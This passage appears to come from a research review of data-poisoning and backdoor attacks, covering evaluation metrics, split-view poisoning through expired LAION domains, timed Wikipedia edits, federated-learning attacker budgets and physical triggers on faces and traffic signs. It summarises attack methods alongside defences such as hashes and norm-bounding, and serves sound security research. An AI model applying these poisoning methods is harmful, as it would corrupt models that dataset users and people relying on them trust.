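One study starts from the weights w of a clean network, computes the gradient g for the target with the wrong label y_p, and finds the smallest step η against g that makes the network predict y_p. A larger η should mean a harder attack. This held for every true class except cats and horses when the study compared the hardest and easiest wrong classes for each.

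Xu and colleagues argue that average success rates mislead both attackers and defenders. An attack with a 79% average may fail on the one picture an attacker cares about, so they recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest pictures. Defenders can't detect a targeted attack from overall accuracy, but they can compute EPA in advance and give the most vulnerable pictures extra checks, such as testing whether several networks give different predictions.

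Testing the hardest pictures matters most when the attacker can't choose the target. The retailer with the spam filter, for example, has to attack the competitor's email, however hard it is. An attacker who would be happy with any of a hundred targets can pick an easy one, as Shafahi and colleagues recommended, so the average success rate is too low an estimate for that attacker. Reporting only the hardest pictures would hide this risk. Easy targets may matter less, though, because a system that often gets a picture wrong without any poison is already unreliable there. Reporting the whole range of results would cover both kinds of attacker.

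### Counting the best of several attempts

Some evaluations give the attacker several attempts and count a success if any of them works. This is best-of-k scoring, where k is the number of attempts, and one study of poisoned language-model agents uses 32. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 32, this is 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%. Small changes in the single-attempt rate make a large difference:

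| Success per attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 97% |

Best-of-k is a fair measure when the attacker can easily try again, one success is enough and failures don't alert the defender. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so an attacker might send it 32 times. An automated agent that handles thousands of tasks gives an attack many chances to succeed without any effort from the attacker. In such cases, a 1% success rate per attempt greatly understates the risk.

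Counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works is misleading when the attacker gets only one chance. Someone who poisons a public dataset has to wait for a company to train on it, and an image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it is run on the same picture. If the poison has a 1% chance of working on the trained model, the company's risk from that model is 1%.

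The formula also gives too high an answer when the success rate differs from one request to another, because the attempts are then not independent. If the 1% average arises because the attack always works on one request in a hundred and never on the others, repeating each request 32 times would still succeed on only 1% of requests. Most real cases are probably less extreme, but the formula still exaggerates. Researchers therefore have to run the k attempts on each request and count the requests on which at least one succeeds, rather than calculate the score from an average.

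A clean model that misbehaves by accident in 1% of attempts will also score 27.5% on best-of-32, because a single misbehaviour in 32 attempts counts as a success. Papers that report a best-of-k score should therefore include the clean model's score for the same k, and preferably the single-attempt rate, so that readers can compare results across papers.

Researchers can also produce a best-of-k score without meaning to. If they try ten versions of an attack, run ten trials of each and publish the best result, there is a 43% chance that the published success rate will be 80% or more, even if every version really works only half the time. Rerunning the chosen version with new seeds and targets would remove this bias.

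### Narrow tests in research on defences

Narrow test conditions are also common in research on backdoor defences. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on these defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of small, simple greyscale images. (In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% tested *only* on these two.) About 20% used ImageNet. The typical paper used three datasets and one to three types of network, most often from the ResNet family.

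The papers also tested a narrow range of attacks. The five tested most often dated from 2021 or earlier, and most of them used visible triggers and changed labels. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Only nine of the 183 papers reported how well the attack was hidden.

Narrow tests of defences lead readers to underestimate backdoors, whereas easy targets in attack papers lead them to overestimate poisoning.

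Abad and colleagues tested a selection of the defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the defences NAD and PDB cut the ASR to between 10% and 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet, NAD severely reduced accuracy and PDB did not finish within the time limit. Only Metasift worked there, with an ASR below 1% and an accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift left the networks with an accuracy of 9% to 13%, too low to be useful. A developer who chose a defence from its results on one dataset could have picked one that fails on another.

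The researchers ran each defence with the default settings in its published code, because most of the original papers gave no clear method for choosing settings in a new situation. They acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of the defences work. They also tested only image classifiers.

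## Could an attacker control as much training data as the papers assume?

Whether a real attacker could control as much data as the papers assume depends on the attack's goal and where the victim gets the data. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled enough of one public image dataset to make a model misclassify chosen pictures. The same method could not have poisoned 1% of the data, a common rate in image experiments, and attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy need even more. In federated learning, where many devices train one shared model, researchers have often assumed that the attacker controls hundreds of times more devices than experts consider realistic.

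### Poison rates in experiments

Many of the image attacks described so far altered about 1% of the training data, and Jiang and colleagues altered 5% of their EEG recordings. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested backdoors at 5%, 10% and 20% on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They put a white 3×3 square in the corner of some training pictures and labelled them all as one class. The ASR was between 96.7% and 100% at every rate.

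We can learn little from these results about how much poison an attacker needs, because even the lowest rate worked almost every time. The training sets had 8,000 pictures, or about 800 per class. A 20% rate put 1,600 poisoned pictures into the attacker's class, twice as many as the genuine ones, and even at a 5% rate a third of the class was poisoned. Anybody who looked through that class would have seen the wrong objects with white squares on them. The study attacked three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network, and used one fixed seed. Xu and colleagues and Souri and colleagues found that other attacks often succeeded less at lower rates.

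The meaning of a poison rate depends on how researchers calculate it and on the sizes of the dataset and the attacked class. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of poisoned pictures by the number of clean ones, so its 10% poison rate is 9.1% of the whole training set. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the whole training set.

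Some of these attackers also need more than the ability to add data. Kirci and Gursoy assume the attacker can read the entire training set and train a substitute model on it. The attacker puts the trigger into the texts for which the substitute's predictions are least certain, which raised the ASR compared with choosing texts at random. Assuming this access is reasonable for a public dataset but not for a company's private one. Of the nine well-known image backdoors that Dunnett and colleagues list, four require the attacker to run the training itself, so the poison rate hardly limits those attacks.

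### Expired web addresses

Most researchers assume that the attacker can change the training data, then study what happens. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set at all. They found two ways to do so that took little money or skill.

One attack exploits how developers share very large image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of 408 million web addresses with a caption for each picture, and every developer who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. By then, some of the domain names have expired. Whoever registers one decides which pictures later downloaders receive from it, although the captions stay the same. This is called split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who use it see different pictures.

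At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar dataset, would have cost no more than $60 a year. The table shows how many pictures are in several shares of LAION-400M.

| Share of LAION-400M | Pictures | What the share represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025% | 1,000 | the poison in Carlini and colleagues' test attack |
| 0.01% | about 41,000 | what $60 a year would have bought |
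| 0.05% | about 204,000 | the least that $1,000 would have bought |
| 0.71% | about 2.9 million | everything on expired domains |
| 1% | about 4.1 million | a common poison rate in image experiments |

The fourth row shows the upper limit of this method: an attacker who bought every expired domain would control less than 1% of LAION-400M. In the three parts of the later LAION-5B, expired domains held between 0.29% and 0.55% of the images. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains held 3.7% to 6.5% of the images in three face datasets from 2010 to 2015, and $1,000 was enough to buy domains holding at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used.

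To test whether so little poison was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained one image model on it. They chose pictures whose captions suited the attack and whose domains were for sale for $1,000 in total. The poison was meant to make the model misclassify a particular image, and this worked 60% of the time. In another test, it was meant to make a safety filter reject a particular image as unsuitable, and this worked more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is rough because the researchers used only ten target classes. If each class counted as a single attempt, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points.

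This attacker could replace pictures completely, because nobody checks 400 million of them by hand. Attackers in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. A low success rate under such a strict limit is therefore weak evidence about attacks on unchecked web data.

The poison only reaches developers who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, the researchers bought several domains for each dataset and recorded the requests, without serving any images. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. A company that had already saved its own copy was safe from later purchases, but that copy might have already contained poison. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and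 some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. In CC3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original images, one domain had changed owners and was serving different images, but these were advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, though that search was less thorough because about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand.

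Dataset makers can block the method by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Several did so after the researchers contacted them. But hash checks also reject harmless changes, and websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper did not include hashes.

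### Wikipedia snapshots

The other way to poison training data is through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on the full copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is in place when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently. The program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to appear shortly before the article is copied.

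Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records to estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They calculated these figures without making any edits themselves. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block an attacker long before an attack reached that scale, because it limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses. They also picked the best timing in hindsight. However, they counted only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again.

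How much training data an attacker can alter by editing Wikipedia depends on how much of the dataset comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text collection. Edits to 6.5% of the articles would therefore affect at most roughly 5% of BERT's training text and 0.1% of the Pile, and less if each edit changed only part of an article. An attacker with a narrow aim may need far less than 6.5%, and in language-model pretraining the number of poisoned documents required seems to grow little as the dataset grows.

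Wikipedia could make the attack harder by waiting a day before releasing each copy and removing any edits that trusted editors had undone in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting five minutes would catch about 50% of the edits that editors eventually undo, and waiting a day would catch 90%. The delay would help less in languages with few editors, and not at all against changes that look correct to a human reader.

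### How much poison an attack on overall accuracy needs

An attacker who wants a model to do badly on everything has a harder task, because all the clean data counteracts the poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much poison it takes to push a model to a particular set of bad weights. They measure the poison as a ratio to the clean data, so 100% means as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

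Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so that no small change to the weights reduces the error. To make training settle at w, the poison's gradient has to cancel that of the clean data:

g_clean(w) + r · g_poison(w) = 0

Lu and colleagues then look only at the part of each gradient that points along w, by taking the inner product with w:

⟨w, g_clean⟩ = −r · ⟨w, g_poison⟩

At a bad set of weights, the left side is usually positive, because the clean data pulls the model away from w. The poison has to pull back equally hard. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, one example with two possible labels contributes −t / (1 + eᵗ) to ⟨w, g_poison⟩. Here t is large and positive when w classifies the example correctly with confidence, and negative when w gets it wrong. This contribution is never lower than about −0.28, whatever example the attacker invents. An example that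 w gets right with great confidence barely affects training, and one that w gets wrong pulls the model away from w. Only examples that w gets right with moderate confidence help to hold the weights in place, and each of them helps a little. The minimum ratio is therefore

r ≥ τ = ⟨w, g_clean⟩ / 0.28

If ⟨w, g_clean⟩ is negative, the threshold τ is zero. Below the threshold, no attack can make training settle at w. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number, has no such minimum, because a single example with extreme enough values can pull on the model without limit. In theory, any amount of poisoned data is enough.

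To test the threshold, the researchers picked weights that made each model much less accurate, then built poisoned data to steer training towards those weights. They trained each victim model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data combined. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Victim | Accuracy without poison | Loss at r = 3% | Loss at r = 100% | Threshold τ | Loss at r = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
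| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 23.0 | 67.0 | 115% | 69.7 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0% | 6.1 | 12.1 | 248% | 19.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.1% | 9.6 | 23.8 | 98% | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 18.3 | 129% | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 13.2 | 20.2 | 108% | 22.8 |

Reaching the chosen weights took 1 to 2.5 times as much poison as clean data. At that point the models lost nearly as much accuracy as when the researchers overwrote their weights directly. This threshold applies only to the chosen weights, and smaller amounts of poison can still do harm. With 3% poison aimed at the same weights, the CIFAR-10 model lost 13.7 points of accuracy. The best earlier attack had lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points at the same ratio, so the weak results of older attacks were partly due to the attacks themselves.

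The thresholds in the table are also higher than the proven minimum, because each poisoned example can influence training more when there are more than two classes. The proven minimum is about 4 times lower for the ten-class datasets, at roughly 25% to 63%, and 11 times lower for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, at roughly 10%. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula throughout because it predicted their results better. Exceeding the minimum does not guarantee that an attack on a neural network succeeds, since the attacker also has to influence the layers that produce the internal representation.

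The losses probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The attacker in these experiments knew all the clean training data and could give pixels values outside the normal range. When the researchers limited the MNIST poison to the range of the clean data, the loss at 3% roughly halved, from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer network. A defence that removes outlying examples cut these to 9.7 and 2.3. The researchers also used the same seed for every attack, so we can't tell from these figures how much the results vary between training runs.

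Even a 3% ratio would mean about 12 million pictures in LAION-400M, four times as many as all its expired domains held. An attacker who could plant enough pictures to change how a model classifies one image would still have far too few to lower its overall accuracy. In a small dataset, 3% is much easier to reach. The CIFAR-10 model had 35,000 clean training pictures, so the attacker needed about 1,050 poisoned ones. A company that trains on its users' files might well receive that many from one person.

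### How many devices an attacker can control

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of devices, which train it on their own data and return only their updates, the changes to the model. Google has used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri. The attacker's budget here is the share of devices the attacker controls.

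In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. They compared the conditions in earlier studies with those they considered realistic for a service with many devices.

| Condition | Earlier studies | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in total | 50 to 100 | thousands to 10 billion |
| Devices taking part in each round | all of them | a small fraction |
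| Share with altered data | 20% to 50% | up to 0.1% |
| Share the attacker has taken over | 20% to 50% | up to 0.01% |

Gboard had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its devices would be 250 million phones. The last two rows differ because feeding a phone bad data is easier than breaking into it. An attacker who breaks in can send any update (model poisoning), whereas altered data only affects the update through normal training (data poisoning). Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a device at about $25, so 0.01% of Gboard's devices would cost about $2.5 million, not counting the cost of breaking into them and avoiding detection. They argue that anyone with such a botnet would earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

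The realistic shares are informed guesses based on surveys of the field and a discussion among experts. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which knows its own systems well but has an interest in making them look safe.

The researchers then designed attacks stronger than existing ones and ran them at the realistic shares. The server averaged the updates with no defence. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

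| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Earlier researchers had claimed that a single malicious device could stop such a system from learning at all. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the server picks devices. In the FEMNIST simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 devices for each round. With 0.1% of devices compromised, only about 5% of rounds include a compromised device. With 25% compromised, a typical round includes about a dozen.

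The data-poisoning results support the researchers' conclusion that these systems are "highly robust" even without a defence, but the model-poisoning results support it much less well. Taking over 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, and the researchers say elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company. A later part of the paper gives conflicting FEMNIST losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning.

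Two features of the test make model poisoning look weaker than it may be. When the server only averages updates, one hijacked device can ruin the shared model by sending an enormous one. But the researchers scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that collapsed late in training could still score well. They also had only 25 or 50 devices take part in each round, although they say real systems may use up to 5,000. If 0.01% of devices were hijacked, at least one would take part in about 0.5% of rounds with 50 devices, but in 39% of rounds with 5,000. The researchers found that larger rounds made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging. The CIFAR-10 figure is also doubtful because 0.01% of the 1,000 simulated devices is a tenth of a device.

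Simple defences make a bigger difference than these doubts. One of them, norm-bounding, limits the size of each update. If the length ‖u‖ of an update u is greater than a limit L, the server shrinks it to

u · L / ‖u‖

and then averages as usual. A hijacked device can no longer overwhelm the others with one huge update. At the realistic shares, norm-bounding kept the loss to 1 point or less on all three datasets. More elaborate defences did about as well, but they are slower, and some do harm when there is no attack. One called Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attacker, compared with 86.6% for norm-bounding or plain averaging. In a longer test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of devices hijacked, norm-bounding lost less than 5 points and two of the elaborate defences lost nothing.

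Limiting how many examples each device may contribute also works well against data poisoning. For the results in the table above, each compromised device had at least 20,000 poisoned examples, although an ordinary device had about 20 examples in FEMNIST and about 50 in CIFAR-10. When each compromised device had up to 1,000 times the ordinary number of examples, the damage on these two datasets was negligible, even if the attacker controlled 1% of the devices.

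Some federated systems have only a few members, such as banks or hospitals that train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in these systems, even with plain averaging, because the many honest customers outweighed the few malicious ones. They did not test hijacked members. They argue that an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run network for a long time, and that members who cheated would break their contracts. That may be true of banks, but the argument depends on how well each member protects its systems.

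### Backdoors in federated learning

These findings cover attacks on overall accuracy, but a backdoor needs far less influence over the shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor in a federated system with modern defences, while similar mislabelling aimed at overall accuracy has no effect even on an undefended system.

Researchers disagree about backdoors in federated learning. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), co-written by Peter Kairouz, tested norm-bounding against an attacker who wanted the model to misclassify data from a few chosen devices. A 2021 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, including Kairouz, reported that the defence also works against attacks on overall accuracy.

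*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) presented the edge-case backdoor, in which the attacker teaches the model to misclassify inputs that are unlikely to occur in ordinary data. For a model that reads modern handwritten digits, for example, the attacker can use digits from historical documents. According to *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker handles norm-bounding by training the malicious update to stay within the size limit.

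This works because norm-bounding limits the size of an update but not what the model learns from it. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change the model's answers on almost every input, and every honest device's updates work against that. Few honest devices have examples of the rare inputs that the backdoor targets, so they probably do little to correct it. The backdoor's reach is limited, though, since the model still behaves normally on nearly everything users give it.

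The two papers are consistent with both conclusions, since norm-bounding can stop crude backdoors that depend on oversized updates, but an attacker with a narrower goal can work within the limit. Neither the limit on update size nor the use of rare inputs changes how many devices a real attacker can control.

Studies of backdoors often assume the attacker controls a single device. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite one such attack that made a model misclassify one chosen example every time under plain averaging. But in a system with a billion devices and 5,000 per round, a given device would take part about once in 200,000 rounds. To take part regularly, the attacker would need many devices, and training by honest devices can gradually remove a backdoor between the attacker's rounds. A later attack, Neurotoxin, is designed to make the backdoor last by changing only the weights that honest devices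 rarely change.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows also need checking. Zhang and colleagues built a common benchmark for 15 attacks and 17 defences, because most earlier studies had tested defences separately, against few attacks and in different setups. Several of the benchmark's attacks on overall accuracy assume that malicious devices can see or estimate honest devices' updates. One backdoor attack multiplies the malicious update so that it replaces the shared model. The right multiple depends on the number of participants and a server setting, which devices normally don't know, so the attacker has to estimate the multiple by trial and error.

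Zhang and colleagues judge in their review that defences such as Krum can effectively stop early, simple attacks, which send random noise or reverse the direction of an update. Later attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" are harder to detect because they keep each change within the normal spread of honest updates. "A Little Is Enough" assumes that honest devices hold similar data, but phones usually don't, since their owners type, photograph and say different things.

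## Do triggers still work when they are physical objects?

An attacker who has poisoned enough training data still has to show the trigger to the finished model. In most image experiments, a program pastes an identical patch into the same place in the training and test pictures. A real attacker usually can't edit a picture between the victim's camera and the victim's model, so they have to stick an object on a road sign or wear it, and the camera records it from different angles and distances and in different light. Triggerless attacks are similarly sensitive to changes in the picture. Mirroring the target picture cut feature collision's success rate to 7% in the shared rerun.

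### Moving the trigger by a few pixels

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues measured how closely the test trigger has to match the training trigger. They used Gu and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner. The attack success rate was 100% when the square stayed in place and below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the success rate sharply, but brightening them made little difference.

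They then altered whole test pictures by mirroring them or by shrinking them four pixels and adding a blank border. They also tested an attack with a semi-transparent trigger and a clean-label attack. The table shows the ASR against a ResNet-34, in percent. In the "varied" rows, the training program flipped and shrank each poisoned picture at random, so the trigger appeared in many positions and sizes.

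| Attack | Test picture unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Patch, varied in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Semi-transparent trigger | 100 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Semi-transparent trigger, varied in training | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Clean-label attack | 98.7 | 98.8 | 4.8 |
| Clean-label attack, varied in training | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.7 |

A small change to the picture almost eliminated every backdoor trained with a fixed trigger, except that the clean-label attack survived mirroring because its trigger is symmetric. Varying the trigger during training restored nearly all of the attacks' success.

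When a victim crops and flips the training pictures, the patch also appears in several positions, which probably helps the backdoor work on camera images. An attacker must control training to change the trigger at every step, but one who only supplies data could put the trigger in a different place in each poisoned picture.

Li and colleagues also printed some of the attacked pictures and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary patch failed and the varied patch worked on every picture shown, but the demonstration was too small to give a usable success rate.

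### Objects worn on the face

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used real objects as triggers from the start. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. They fine-tuned three pretrained face-recognition networks on the photographs, labelling people who wore the chosen object as one particular volunteer. Training included flips, rotations and shifts, and the poison rate was 25%. The table shows the ASR, in percent, averaged over the ten possible targets.

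| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

Clean networks identified about 10% of the people wearing the objects as the target, the chance rate for ten people. The results for six of the objects are strong evidence that a backdoor can work without an identical digital patch. The paper says all six exceeded 90%, but white tape did not on DenseNet.

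The volunteers wore the same objects in the training and test photographs, which made the test easier. But the bandana still worked 95% of the time in a separate check that used video from a different phone in a new setting. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs also left the attack success rate high for the larger objects.

The attack needed many poisoned photographs. The researchers kept 80% of their 535 clean photographs for training, so a 25% poison rate means roughly 143 poisoned photographs labelled with the target's name, compared with about 43 genuine ones. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* that physical backdoors of this kind need wrongly labelled photographs, which people can easily spot.

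Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker with less control, who supplied photographs of only ten of the 75 people in the dataset and poisoned a quarter of them. The attack success rate was 97% or more for four objects, 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

An attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the trigger object to plant a backdoor. In one experiment, the poisoned training images were ordinary portraits with sunglasses or a bandana digitally pasted on. Real sunglasses and bandanas worn by people then activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones did.

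### Why earrings failed

The earrings failed even though they are about the same size as the tattoos, which worked, so size does not explain the failure. The researchers found that the network relied mostly on the face and largely ignored the edges of the picture. When they digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the attack success rate against VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses from the face to the neck cut it from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana cut it from 98% to 72%.

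The 85% result for earrings on DenseNet is misleading because the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 63%. The researchers think the network could not use the earrings, so it linked other facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target's name. It then gave that name to people who wore nothing unusual, which the victim would probably notice.

### Backdoors that similar objects activate

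When a trigger is an everyday object, similar objects can activate the backdoor by accident, and the attack success rate doesn't count these activations. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers wearing 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. A developer who saw the model identify every hat wearer as the same person would start looking for the cause.

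The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. Its average false activation rate was 20%, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was partly because three volunteers in the clean data happened to wear eyeglasses, which taught the network that glasses alone do not identify the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

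An attacker can reduce false activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced false activations but did not eliminate them. The attacker therefore has to supply even more data and choose an object that has few lookalikes but is common enough to attract no attention.

Real objects did help the attacker evade defences. Spectral Signatures, a method that looks for statistical outliers among a network's internal representations, found only 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. After the researchers removed those and retrained, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. Three other defences also did poorly. Wenger and colleagues suggest that real objects resemble things the network already recognises, whereas an artificial patch stands out. Tests with digital patches can therefore overstate how well defences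 work, as well as attacks.

### Detectors at different angles and distances

Object detectors, which cameras in cars use, draw a box around each thing in a scene and label it. The trigger can appear anywhere in the scene and at any size, so a patch trained at one position and size works poorly at others. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on pictures 640 pixels wide with a patch in the top left corner. When they moved the patch to 144 positions across the picture, the average attack success rate was about 4%. A 50-pixel patch worked 87% of the time at its original size and position, and less often when they resized it.

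*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested physical triggers with a real camera. Its backdoor makes a detector either report many objects that are not there or miss the real ones. The test recorded 100 consecutive frames in each of five viewing-angle zones, from 15° to 165°, and five distance zones, from 1 to 5 metres. Success rates are in percent.

| Trigger | Average over angles | Worst angle | Average over distances | Worst distance |
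|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 27 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| Chessboard | 52 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Cartoon cat | 50 | 15 | 33 | 0 |
| Picture of a basketball | 48 | 14 | 38 | 0 |
| Real basketball | 76 | 58 | 75 | 41 |

At the best angle, every trigger worked on 88% to 95% of frames, so a test from that angle alone would have made the fixed patterns look reliable. For the real basketball, the researchers also trained the detector on AI-generated images of varied basketballs. The gain may come from this variety, from the real ball or from both. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 100 of them are much weaker evidence than 100 separate scenes. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process.

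### Stickers on real traffic signs

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected a test set of real traffic signs with triggers on them. In one example, the trigger makes a detector classify a give-way sign as a 110 km/h sign. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) used this set in *BadDet+* to compare attacks on four detectors. They trained the detectors on street pictures with a blue square stamped on some signs, then tested them on both stamped pictures and the real signs. In the table, BadDet is a relabelling attack meant to make the detector report a chosen wrong sign, and UBA is a hiding attack meant to make it miss the sign. All figures are percentages.

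| Detector | Relabelling, stamped | Relabelling, real | Correct sign also reported, real | Hiding, stamped | Hiding, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93 | 80 | 81 | 62 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96 | 94 | 99 | 4 | 1 |
| DINO | 94 | 80 | 22 | 28 | 27 |
| YOLOv5 | 97 | 82 | 22 | 65 | 38 |

The attack success rate (ASR) for relabelling fell by at most 15 points on real signs. But ASR usually counts an attack as successful whenever the detector reports the wrong sign, even if it also reports the correct one. Faster R-CNN reported both on nearly every real sign, so its 94% ASR is weak evidence of what a car would do. DINO and YOLOv5 usually reported the wrong sign instead of the correct one.

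Hiding objects worked much less well, and the result depended on the detector. A variant that deletes the boxes of objects with triggers from the training data hid 70% of real signs from DINO but less than 1% from Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues argue that earlier papers overstated how well hiding attacks work by measuring the fall in a detector's overall score, which duplicate and misplaced boxes also lower.

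Doan and colleagues' attack adds photographs of physical triggers to the training data. In this comparison, its relabelling version had a higher success rate on real signs than on stamped ones with all four detectors, for example 77% against 60% on FCOS. This is more evidence that training on triggers like those the camera will capture closes the gap between stamped and real signs. Its success rate on real signs was still lower than BadDet's, though the comparison comes from Dunnett and colleagues, who were promoting an attack of their own.

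The paper's own attack penalises the detector during training whenever it recognises the true class of an object with a trigger. It hid 93% to 98% of stamped signs and 60% to 85% of real ones, but it requires control of the training process. For attackers who can only alter data, poisoning every eligible picture did not fix the weaknesses on every detector.

### Lasers, traffic cones and heat

Attackers who only supply data have also succeeded against traffic-sign classifiers. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) digitally added laser spots to training images, then pointed real lasers at real signs. The attack success rates for three types of laser were 90.5%, 93.2% and 95.3%. The researchers had tuned the digital spots to make the physical attack stronger, and the classifier only had to identify signs.

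A backdoor triggered by traffic cones worked less often on real roads than in simulation. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a lane detector on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the cones activated its backdoor in 57% of 100 photographs. The detector had not trained on pictures from the real setting. Adding artificial rain, blur or occlusion cut the rate to between 45% and 49%. The paper calls these drops slight, although rain lowered the rate by about a fifth.

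*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, 2024) reports almost no gap between digital and physical results for a thermal camera. The attack success rate reached 98.21% on digital pictures and 98.38% at a traffic intersection and a car park. Both figures are the best results rather than averages. A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light, so changes in lighting probably affect it less.

The sign and cone tests measured success on individual images, but a moving car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches. A backdoor that works in half of those images could fail if the car combines its readings, or succeed if one wrong reading is enough to make it brake.

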